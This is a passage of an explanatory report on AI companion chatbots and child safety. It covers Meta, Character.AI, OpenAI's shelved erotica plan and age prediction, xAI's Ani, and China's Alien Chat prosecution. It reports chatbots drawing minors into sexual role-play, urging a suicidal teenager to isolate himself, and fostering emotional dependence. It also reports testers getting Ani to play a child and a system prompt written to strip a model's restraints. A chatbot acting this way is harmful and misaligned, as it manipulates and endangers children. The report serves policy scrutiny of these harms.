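Later in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle claims by a much larger group of attorneys general that it had designed its platforms to be addictive to children. Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, reports that the deal, which needed court approval, included stronger age verification and a nightly block for under-18s. Torrez, who was already drafting a state bill on chatbots, told her that the deal lacked New Mexico's ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. Other attorneys general may bring their own cases. Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state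 AGs following Meta settlement*, quote Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, calling chatbots "a comparable concern".

### What teenagers can do on Meta's services now

Outside New Mexico, Meta chose most of the limits on teenagers' conversations with its chatbots. After the Reuters story, it said it would train the chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In October 2025, it restricted teenagers' Instagram accounts by default to material that would suit a PG-13 film (Fortune, 2025) and applied the same standard to their chats with AI. A teenager needs a parent's permission to change the setting.

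In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, the personas that it and its users create, until it had built a new version with parental controls. The suspension would apply to anyone who had given a teenager's birth date or whom Meta's software classified as under 18. It is unclear whether Meta has since restored teenagers' access.

Teenagers can still use Meta AI, the assistant that had engaged in sexual role-play with the Journal's test accounts. Its default setting is for ages 13 and over, and parents can choose a stricter one. Since April 2026, parents who turn on supervision have been able to see the topics their child raises with the AI in Meta's social apps, and in October Meta extended this to the separate Meta AI app. Parents see topics from the past seven days but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*,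 2026). In July Meta also said it would alert parents when a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026).

Showing parents only the topics of conversations gives teenagers some privacy but makes romantic exchanges hard to detect. A parent might learn that a child had asked about relationships or creative writing, but not that the chatbot had said it loved the child. The controls also help only if a parent turns on supervision.

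### Written rules or outside tests

Some of Meta's standards were badly wrong, but their precision was useful. A company that relies on contractors to make thousands of judgements needs to give them detailed examples. A rule against "inappropriate" conversation would have left each annotator to guess what it meant. Detailed rules are also easier to criticise, at least for people who can read them. Meta's lawyers, engineers and ethicist had approved the passages on children, yet the company withdrew them within weeks of a reporter's questions. If the rules had been public, someone would probably have objected much sooner.

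Outside tests examine the product itself, which matters because a company can write good rules and still release a chatbot that breaks them. This is roughly what happened with explicit role-play on Meta AI. But testers can try only a small share of possible conversations, and their results go out of date whenever the company changes the model. They also cannot easily tell whether a bad reply is a malfunction or company policy. A tester who saw Meta AI declare its love to a 13-year-old would probably have reported a failed safeguard, although Meta's rules allowed the reply.

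The strongest arrangement would be to publish the rules and let outsiders test the chatbot against them, with failure rates that others could compare over time. Meta would then need better figures to dismiss bad results as unrepresentative. After the leak, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) argued for more openness. He called such documents some of the best available evidence of how these systems can be expected to behave, though he understood why Meta had kept this one confidential.

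Publishing detailed examples could help people get round the safeguards, so a company might reasonably withhold some of them. Meta could have safely published its rule on romance with children, because it would not have helped anyone do this. A more serious problem with publication is that companies may respond to embarrassment by writing less down. Vague rules would be safer to publish and harder to criticise, but they would give annotators less guidance and testers nothing definite to check.

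An independent auditor could read confidential rules and test the product without making the rules or the tests public. Under Meta's settlement with the attorneys general, an auditor will check the company's compliance for five years. But the settlement does not ban romantic conversations between chatbots and minors, so the auditor will have no rule against them to enforce.

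## Character.AI: from a filtered teenage version to excluding minors

Character.AI went further than Meta in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It had previously offered one product for all ages, then a separate model for teenagers, but both had let sexual conversations through.

### One product for all ages

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character Technologies in 2021. They opened Character.AI on the web in September 2022 and released phone apps in May 2023. Users write many of its personas, often modelling them on celebrities or characters from games, films and children's television. The Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, puts the number of personas at more than 100 million by August 2025.

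For about two years, Character.AI gave teenagers and adults the same model with the same filters. The minimum age was 13, though app stores rated the app 12+ until July 2024, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Users entered a date of birth, which nobody checked. The company's rules banned pornographic content for everyone, but such a ban can replace an age check only if the filters work.

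The best-known account of how this failed comes from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida that October. According to her complaint, Sewell had highly sexual conversations with personas based on *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them and could not go a day without it. He told it about his suicidal thoughts, and it urged him not to be close to anyone else. His parents noticed that he had become withdrawn but, like most parents at the time, had never heard of this kind of software.

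The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died in November 2023, made similar allegations in a Colorado suit in September 2025, saying that several personas had drawn her into sexual conversations, some of them violent. Other families sued in Texas, Colorado and New York. No court has decided whether the chatbots caused either death. Causation would be hard to establish, because a child who is already unhappy may also spend more time with a chatbot. The allegations about what the chatbots wrote are easier to check, because the complaints reproduce parts of the conversations.

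### The ruling on free speech

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment, which limits the American government's power to restrict speech, protected its chatbots' output. A chatbot has no rights of its own, so the company relied partly on its users' right to receive information.

Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the request in May 2025. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The company had compared its product with video games and other protected media, and Conway wanted it to explain why words strung together by a language model should also count as expression.

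She also let Garcia's product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed through its personas. That distinction matters for age checks because a failure to check a user's age is harder to defend as expression than a love scene is.

Conway did not decide whether chatbot output is protected, leaving that for later in the case, and other courts do not have to follow a district judge's ruling. In June, the company asked permission to appeal immediately, warning that the order could affect millions of people's access to information, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, ending the best chance so far for an appeals court to rule on whether chatbot output is protected. *A Huge Cache of Underage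 Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the settlement amount is undisclosed.

### A separate model for teenagers

On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced changes to make its models for minors less likely to produce suggestive content. It also added a notice after an hour's use and a pop-up directing users who mentioned self-harm to a helpline. On 9 December 2024, two families sued in Texas. Their complaint described explicit conversations on test accounts with a stated age of 13. Three days later, the company announced a fuller version for teenagers. Three days is too short to build a new model, so the work must have started earlier, but the lawsuits probably affected when the company announced it.

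The teenage version had three main parts. First, the model had extra training. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes this training as intended to prevent romantic and suggestive exchanges. On paper, this was stricter than Meta's standards, which at the time allowed romance with children. Second, stricter classifiers checked the model's replies. The company's guidelines, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines*, describe these classifiers as "more conservative" than the adult ones. Third, teenagers could talk only to a narrower set of personas, which the company's safety staff were supposed to have reviewed, and could no longer publish their own.

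Limiting the personas was a sensible addition, but a reviewer sees a persona's name and description, not its future conversations. A prince from a fantasy novel can look harmless in review and still start acting as a user's boyfriend over a long conversation.

In March 2025 the company added a weekly report showing parents how long their child had spent on the app and with which personas, but not the content of their conversations. Journalists quickly found that children could easily get round it. The whole teenage version also relied on users to give their true age, so a child who had registered as an adult got the adult model and no report went to their parents.

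### Fifty hours on children's accounts

Two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested the teenage version in 2025 and published the results that September. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children and talked to Character.AI's personas for about 50 hours. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or roughly one every four and a half minutes.

| Category | Harmful interactions | Share |
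|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | 15% |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |

The test accounts were registered as children's and received Character.AI's restricted product, so the company could not blame the results on users who had lied about their age. The model, the classifiers and the choice of personas all failed, and too often for a few unlucky replies to explain it.

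The rate of one harmful interaction every four and a half minutes is much weaker evidence of what an ordinary teenager would have met. The researchers chose the personas and wrote the child's side of each conversation. A teenager who used the app to practise Spanish might have met no harmful interactions, while one who sought out romance might have met more. The count also depends on how fast the tester types and how a reader divides the conversation, since one long scene could be counted as many harmful interactions or just one. The categories also differ in severity. A persona that begs a child not to leave is a problem, but a milder one than a persona that simulates a sexual relationship.

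Both groups campaign for tighter rules, so it would help to have other people code the same transcripts without knowing where they came from. A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't run the same conversations on adult accounts, so the test shows that the second stage failed but not how much it improved on the first. The teenage version may have removed most sexual content and still left 296 cases, or it may have made almost no difference.

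### The end of open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day at first, then reduce the limit in steps. The company cited concerns from regulators, safety experts and parents. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told *The New York Times* that for teenagers, "chatbots are not the way for entertainment", as quoted in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*.

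The exclusion was narrower than some headlines suggested. Teenagers kept their accounts and could still read their old conversations, make videos and use Stories, a feature in which they set up a scene between personas and watch it unfold. Kentucky alleges that Stories still showed them explicit and romantic relationships. Even if that is right, Stories has no character that addresses the child directly, remembers what they said and asks them to come back, as the characters in the earlier complaints did.

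Under the new policy, the company had to identify which users were under 18 instead of making a romantic role-play model safe for them. At the time, about 20 million people used the service each month, and fewer than 10% said they were under 18. The true share was presumably higher, since some children give a false age, but nobody outside the company could say by how much.

Character.AI now combines the age a user declares with an age its software infers from the user's conversations, activity and any connected social media accounts. The company also said it would use tools from Persona, an identity-checking firm, with a face scan or an identity document as the fallback. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can therefore regain access, but some will refuse to give a photograph or a document to a service that may also hold a record of their sexual role-play.

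A child wrongly classified as an adult gets the full product and has no reason to report the mistake, so the company will hear mostly about adults wrongly classified as minors. A new account also has no conversations to analyse, so a child may have to use the adult service for a while before the software can recognise them.

A hypothetical example shows why the appeal route matters. Suppose the service has 17 million adult users and a million children registered as adults. If the software catches 80% of the children and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it will lock out 800,000 children and 850,000 adults, while 200,000 children will still have access. A more cautious setting would catch more children but also lock out more adults.

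Child safety advocates praised the decision, but doubts about the age checks arose immediately (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025). A critic quoted by Fortune objected that the company had not changed the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent. In early December, the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that researchers had reached the chatbots despite the new checks. This showed that the checks could fail, but a handful of attempts is too few to estimate how often.

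### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first by a state over harm from a chatbot. In August 2025, Texas's attorney general had publicly accused the company of misleading children about mental health.

The families' cases concerned particular children, while Kentucky's main claim is that the company deceived the public. This lets the state avoid the difficult question of what caused a death. Kentucky contrasts the product with the company's promises, such as a statement on Character.AI's website in early 2024 that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". If the state can show that the company knew this was untrue, it could win penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation.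 It also wants an order imposing lasting safeguards, because a company can withdraw voluntary ones at any time.

In its complaint, Kentucky also tries to pre-empt a defence under Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. It argues that a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system, so they are not somebody else's content. This seems right for the replies themselves. It is less clear for a persona that a user wrote, even though the company's model supplied the words.

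The state's evidence on the later stages is harder to judge. The state cites three complaints the company received in the first half of 2025, after the teenage version had started, but their contents are blacked out in the public copy of the lawsuit. Its claim that the age checks of late 2025 do not work rests on the *60 Minutes* report and on "information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they expect to prove later. The company's bankruptcy has since complicated any penalty. American law usually lets a state continue a consumer protection case against a bankrupt company, but the state must then seek any money through the bankruptcy, along with other creditors.

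### Whether excluded teenagers moved to worse services

One objection to excluding minors is that they will move to less safe services. *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a commentary by the international law firm CMS on British plans for a similar ban, asserts that this has already begun. It says that after Character.AI's decision, some smaller developers launched services to attract the displaced teenagers and advertised them on social media. It describes such services as quick to build, cheap to run and "generally far less safe".

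CMS gives no figures or source, and its claim has several parts that need separate evidence. New services may have advertised to teenagers without attracting many of them. The teenagers who did join may never have used Character.AI. The services may also be no worse than what Character.AI offered in 2025, which was bad by the campaign groups' count.

The claim is partly plausible. A small developer can take a free model that hobbyists have already adapted for role-play and build an app around it in a few weeks. Replika's users showed how strongly people can react to losing a companion, and a teenager who loses one might well look for a replacement. But a new service cannot offer the same companion with the same memories. Excluded teenagers also had easier options than an obscure app. Some presumably stayed on Character.AI classed as adults, some turned to general assistants, and some must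 have lost interest.

The Australian survey described earlier could not detect whether children moved from one service to another, because it asked whether they had *ever* used each one. A service that started in 2026 also might not have been on the list. Better evidence would come from tracking the same teenagers, or the apps on their phones, from before November 2025 until some months afterwards. Character.AI's records could show how many accounts it closed to chat, but not whether their owners moved to other services.

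Displacement would also have to be large to make the exclusion harmful overall. If the new services are five times as dangerous for each user, total harm would rise only if more than one in five of the teenagers who stopped using Character.AI moved to them. If they are twice as dangerous, more than half would have to move. Nobody has measured how dangerous the new services are by comparison or how many teenagers have moved to them. Displacement is a reasonable worry that regulators should check, but for now it is a weak argument for letting a large service continue to offer romance to 14-year-olds.

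### Bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had legal bills and had never earned enough to cover the cost of running its models. It planned to sell its assets, which included years of private conversations.

Later that month, a large group of states and the federal official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on which data the company could sell. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged an appointment but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

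In mid-November, the company chose an opening bid of $10 million for the platform from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm registered the day before. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The deal needed a court order allowing the company to transfer users' chats without their further consent, and the company's privacy promises would have ended when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

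The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, which they said covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Besides the chats, it included IP addresses, location data and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to flagged users, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said some of the chats came from "kids who were pulled into sexual conversations" (Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The states asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information.

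The company announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or data associated with them. Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move with the platform so that adults can keep using it. The company denies that this amounts to selling data to a data buyer. Both sales still need approval from the court, which is due to hear them on 7 and 8 December.

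Excluding minors' accounts meets much of the states' minimum demand on children, but it protects only the children whom Character.AI has identified. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the software missed them, their conversations will be transferred along with the adults'. The same appears to be true of a 19-year-old who used the app at 16, since the exclusion covers under-18 *users*. The attorneys general had objected to the sale of chats that people wrote when they were minors. To remove those chats, the company would have to sort the messages in adults' accounts by the user's age when they wrote them, using birth dates that it never checked.

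The announcement also leaves open what will happen to the 2.1 million accounts left behind. Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for minors a year earlier but kept their old conversations available for them to reread. Unless someone deletes these conversations, they will remain with a bankrupt company that is selling its other assets.

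## Sexual chat for adults: OpenAI's plan, xAI's companions and a prosecution in Shanghai

Character.AI kept its ban on pornographic content for adults when it stopped minors from chatting freely. Other developers have wanted to give adults more freedom. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults, then shelved the plan five months later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put a sexualised animated companion in an app rated for 12-year-olds. A Shanghai court sentenced two developers to prison over sexual text their companion app produced.

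### What ChatGPT's rules allowed

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow sexual content in age-appropriate contexts, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'*. In February 2025 OpenAI relaxed its rules on sexual and violent material, a change it called a move away from "AI paternalism", according to Fortune (2025).

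The change was smaller than "grown-up mode" suggests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October, still required ChatGPT to refuse most requests for erotica. Its only absolute prohibition was on sexual content involving minors, real or fictional, though a model could discuss abuse in a factual, non-graphic way. It classed erotica, like gore, as "sensitive" content. A model could produce erotica in contexts such as science, history, news or art, or when a user supplied an explicit text and asked for a translation or edit.

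An example in the document narrows the seemingly generous exception for art. If a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, ChatGPT should write the sexual tension and leave out the explicit details. Apparently, asking for an erotic story did not in itself create an artistic context. A novelist could easily have read the rule differently, and a user complained in the title of a post on OpenAI's community forum that the model refused what the policy allowed.

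The document also made the rule on minors a "root" rule, which no instruction can override, and the rule on erotica a "system" rule, which OpenAI can change through the instructions it places before a conversation. OpenAI could therefore allow erotica for one group of users without changing the rule on minors. It said it was looking for a way to do so while still refusing sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

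### From announcement to indefinite hold

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X in mid-October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and was "not the elected moral police of the world." The announcement surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Hours earlier, the company had introduced a council of eight experts to advise it on wellbeing and AI. Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

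OpenAI missed the December date and then aimed for the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the council, whose members unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had become attached to ChatGPT and then died by suicide, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. Some employees also worried that users might chat compulsively, move towards more extreme material and neglect their real relationships.

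By March, the plan allowed ChatGPT to generate explicit text but not explicit images, audio or video, and a spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The limit prevented the feature from being used to make fake nudes of real people, which users of xAI's chatbot Grok had recently been making in large numbers. It did little to address the council's main worry, because people can become attached to a companion that only writes.

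In early March OpenAI delayed the feature again, saying it had higher priorities. On 26 March it said the plan was on hold indefinitely, as *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists investors among those who objected. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had paused the plan because there was little hard data on how intimate chats affect people and it wanted long-term research, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). Android Authority reports that OpenAI would do this research before deciding on the product.

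OpenAI has neither launched the feature nor formally cancelled it, although some headlines said it had dropped the plan. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests. There is no sign that this has changed since.

### Why it is hard to allow some sexual content

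The Journal also reported that OpenAI was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child abuse or sex without consent. A service that refuses all explicit content can block any sexual language, but one that allows erotica has to work out how old the characters are and whether they consent. A long role-play can easily obscure both.

Allowing erotica also removes a layer of protection. Suppose one filter catches 99% of explicit scenes and another catches 95% of explicit scenes involving a minor. If the service blocks everything explicit, a scene involving a minor gets through only when both filters miss it, which would happen about once in 2,000 attempts if their errors were independent (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005). If the service allows erotica, only the second filter can block such a scene, and one in 20 gets through. Real filters tend to miss the same passages, so the difference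 would be less than a hundredfold, but still large.

Consent is harder to judge than age. Published novels contain rape scenes, and consenting adults sometimes act out scenes in which one of them pretends to resist. A strict filter would block much fiction and role-play of this kind along with the material OpenAI wants to exclude. A company can reasonably accept that, but the adults it was trying to please would then make the same complaints about paternalism.

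### How OpenAI predicts a user's age

To offer erotica to adults, OpenAI also needed to know which users were adults. In January 2026 it began using what it calls age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans. This is a form of age inference, in which a model estimates from an account's data whether its owner is under 18.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when in the day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the current help page, adds the general topics a user discusses. None of these is strong evidence alone, since a nurse on night shifts may be active late at night and a parent may ask for help with algebra homework every evening. But a model can combine many weak signals into a better guess.

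OpenAI said it would default to the safer experience when it was unsure of someone's age or lacked information. Under-18s get limits on several kinds of content, including sexual and romantic role-play. In December 2025, the company had added principles for teenagers to its Model Spec that put safety ahead of other goals. ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, went further. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules cover the non-explicit courtship that Meta's standards had permitted. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Constantin (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of youth and families as saying that the model should not call itself a friend either.

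Adults whom the system wrongly places in the teenage version can appeal through Persona, the identity-checking firm that Character.AI also chose. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. In Italy it may ask for both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona has verified a user, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age. Adults who don't want to verify their age can keep using ChatGPT with the teenage limits.

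Soon after the rollout, ChatGPT put some adults in the teenage version, and they were reluctant to give up their privacy to get out, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. If ChatGPT has roughly a billion adult users, wrongly flagging even 1% of them would put 10 million in the teenage version.

### What the 12% figure means

The opposite error matters more for erotica. According to the Journal's investigation, OpenAI's system at one point took about 12% of minors for adults, and about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Together, these figures give:

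100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000

If every user whom the system took for an adult could have had erotic chats, about 12 million children could have had them too.

This is a rough upper estimate of how many children would have seen erotica, since many would never have asked for it. Altman had also promised erotica to *verified* adults. If OpenAI had required a selfie or a document from everyone who wanted the feature, most of the 12 million would have faced another check. The figure therefore matters most if OpenAI meant to accept an age prediction as sufficient proof, and its public statements did not make clear whether it did.

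The number of children wrongly treated as adults also depends on which children the 12% error rate covers. Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 goes into the teenage version automatically, so the system only has to identify children who claimed to be adults. If half of the 100 million had given their true age, and the error rate applied only to the rest, 6 million children would be wrongly treated as adults.

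The 12% error rate was measured some time before the Journal published its report in March 2026, but neither The Decoder nor Engadget gives the date. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Neither its launch announcement for ChatGPT for Teens nor its help page gives a newer figure. The model has probably changed since, so the rate may be lower now. But there may also be more children to misjudge, because OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). At a 12% error rate, every additional 10 million users under 18 would mean another 1.2 million treated as adults.

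The best outside evidence comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, which tested ChatGPT before and after the August launch with more than 4,000 prompts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days of testing, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

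This does not give an error rate. The testers were presumably adults, and some of their habits may have led the software to classify them as adults. But a user's own statement that they are 13 is stronger evidence of age than the time they log in. People do say such things in jokes and stories, but a system that defaults to caution when a user's age is uncertain should at least have counted the statement as a reason for uncertainty.

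ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play in the institute's tests, although it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. For now, a child whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult gets a chatbot that refuses most erotica. If OpenAI revived its plan to allow sexual chat for adults, that child could get access to it too.

### xAI's Ani

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, took far fewer precautions. In July 2025 it added companions to the app for Grok, its chatbot. The best known was Ani, an animated young woman in a short black dress who spoke aloud and flirted. The app kept a score of the user's relationship with her, and as the score rose she became more sexual and would appear in lingerie. Her instructions, which soon leaked, told the model to play a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. OpenAI's advisers feared that users would become dependent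 on a sexual chatbot, whereas xAI wrote dependence into the persona.

Apple's App Store rated Grok 12+ when Ani appeared. Apple bases its ratings largely on a questionnaire that developers fill in, and the 12+ category allowed only mild or infrequent suggestive material. Ani's sexual behaviour, which was a reward for continued use, did not fit that description. The rating applied to the whole app, so a parent who relied on it would have had no warning about Ani.

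Time magazine found at launch that users could still reach Ani with Grok's Kids Mode switched on. Common Sense Media tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that Kids Mode did not work reliably and that the service did little to identify teenagers. xAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required under-18s to have a parent's permission, much as Replika's once had.

Ani also raised the problem that OpenAI had struggled with. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American group that campaigns against pornography, said its testers had easily got the character to describe herself as a child. The group opposes such products in principle and published no failure rate, so its account shows only that the safeguard could fail. But xAI chose to give Ani a girlish voice and manner, which makes it harder to keep clear in a sexual role-play that the character is an adult.

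OpenAI and xAI both decided in principle to let adults have sexual conversations with their chatbots. OpenAI tried to build the age check first, then lost confidence in the product. xAI released its product with a weak check and faced few immediate consequences. Regulators acted against Grok only after users made sexual images of real people with it.

### The Alien Chat prosecution

Chinese criminal law bans producing obscene material for profit, whatever the customer's age, so a company can't avoid liability by checking ages. Prosecutors in Shanghai applied this ban to Alien Chat, an AI companion app that launched in 2023 and closed in 2024 after the police intervened.

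In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted two of the people who had built and run the app, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. According to Chinese press accounts of the judgment, the app had about 116,000 registered users. About 24,000 of them had paid a total of more than 3.6 million yuan (about $500,000). Investigators sampled 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene.

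The sample included only paying users, who may have had more sexual conversations than the rest, so the 29% may not hold for the whole app. But it was too large for the developers to blame on a few unusual customers.

The court treated the developers as the producers of the obscene text because they had written the system prompt. They had not trained the underlying language model, but in the court's view their instructions removed its moral restraints and let it produce such text continually. The developers said they had wanted to make the companions livelier and more human, not to make pornography.

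The case is difficult because three parties contribute to each reply. A user steers the conversation, an outside company trained the model, and the app's developer connects the two and writes the model's instructions. Unlike a publisher who chooses to print an obscene novel, the Alien Chat developers had not read the conversations before customers received them. But they had loosened the model's limits and charged for the result, which makes them more responsible than a developer whose users get around a working safeguard.

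The privacy of the chats did not protect the developers either. They were charged with producing obscene material for profit, not distributing it, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had shared the text. The offence reaches further than most pornography laws, and could in principle make a developer a criminal for a conversation that one adult wanted and nobody else saw.

Both defendants appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the case on 14 January 2026 and adjourned without a decision. It is unclear whether it has ruled since. At the hearing, the defence disputed how far the prompt had caused the obscene replies. Experts could partly test this by running the same model with and without the prompt on the same user messages and comparing how often it produces explicit text. If it did so almost as often without the prompt, the developers' responsibility would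 look smaller, though they still chose to sell the product.

### China's rules on human-like AI

While the appeal was pending, China wrote rules for AI companions in general. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final measures with four other agencies in April 2026. They took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate human personality and communication to interact emotionally with users, which is close to this report's definition of an AI companion.

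The measures repeat the ban on obscene content for everyone, but they also regulate users' relationships with chatbots. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, even if the conversation is not sexual. They must also take steps against emotional dependence and remind users who have been chatting for two hours to take a break.

China therefore regulates virtual romance and explicit chat separately, whereas OpenAI's plan treated them together. An adult in China may have a virtual girlfriend but not an explicit conversation with her, and a child may have neither. Companies must still work out which users are children, and they can still get this wrong. Such mistakes matter less under China's rules, because a child mistaken for an adult should still not receive explicit content.

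### The arguments over adult freedom

One argument for allowing erotica is that adults in most democracies can lawfully read and write explicit fiction, so it seems odd to forbid a writing tool from helping them. Refusals can also block a novelist's love scene or a frank question about sex. In the research on romantic companions described earlier, users list a sexual outlet among the benefits.

Declining to sell something is not the same as censoring it, and adults who want erotica can find it elsewhere. That argument is weaker for ChatGPT than for a small app, because when a billion people use one product, its owner's taste limits in practice what many of them can write. But the comparison with books is also imperfect, since a novel does not remember its reader, profess love or adjust itself to keep the conversation going.

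This suggests restricting romantic relationships with the chatbot rather than explicit language. A chatbot could write an erotic story about two invented adults and still decline to play the user's lover. OpenAI's advisers were worried mainly about dependence, which a story seems less likely to cause than a partner who is always available. This compromise would not satisfy people who want a chatbot partner, and an interactive story can turn into role-play. But it would address much of the complaint about paternalism with less risk than Ani poses.

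People who think chatbots should refuse all sexual content point to the failure of age checks. They argue that if no check is reliable, the only way to keep erotica from children is not to produce it. This argument is strongest for general assistants, which a great many children use for homework. An adults-only service that required an identity document to sign up would have far fewer children to keep out. But unless a separate firm did the check, the service would hold more sensitive data, linking people's identities to their sexual conversations.

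Refusing to offer sexual chat also protects users less than it might seem to. Character.AI banned pornography, but children still had sexual conversations with its chatbots, and a company with such a ban may conclude that it doesn't need to check ages. A ban on explicit text also does little for an adult who has become dependent on a companion that is affectionate but not sexual.

OpenAI's reason for waiting was that too little is known about the effects. This is true, and caution makes sense for a product that would reach so many people at once. But the same reason could justify waiting forever, since nobody can study the long-term effects of a product that no one uses. OpenAI could learn more without releasing erotica to everyone. Researchers could follow adults who already use sexual companions on other services, or OpenAI could offer the feature to a few thousand volunteers who had shown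 proof of age and compare them over a year with others still on the waiting list. OpenAI could also say in advance what results would lead it to launch or abandon the feature, but it has published no such criteria.

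## Grok's sexualised images and the law on depictions of children

While OpenAI was debating whether to let ChatGPT write erotica, xAI's Grok was producing sexualised pictures of real people, including children, on request. It did this on X, the social network under the same ownership. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and lawmakers added rules on AI-made child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Those rules also affect companion chatbots, because many of them send pictures.

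### What Grok produced on X

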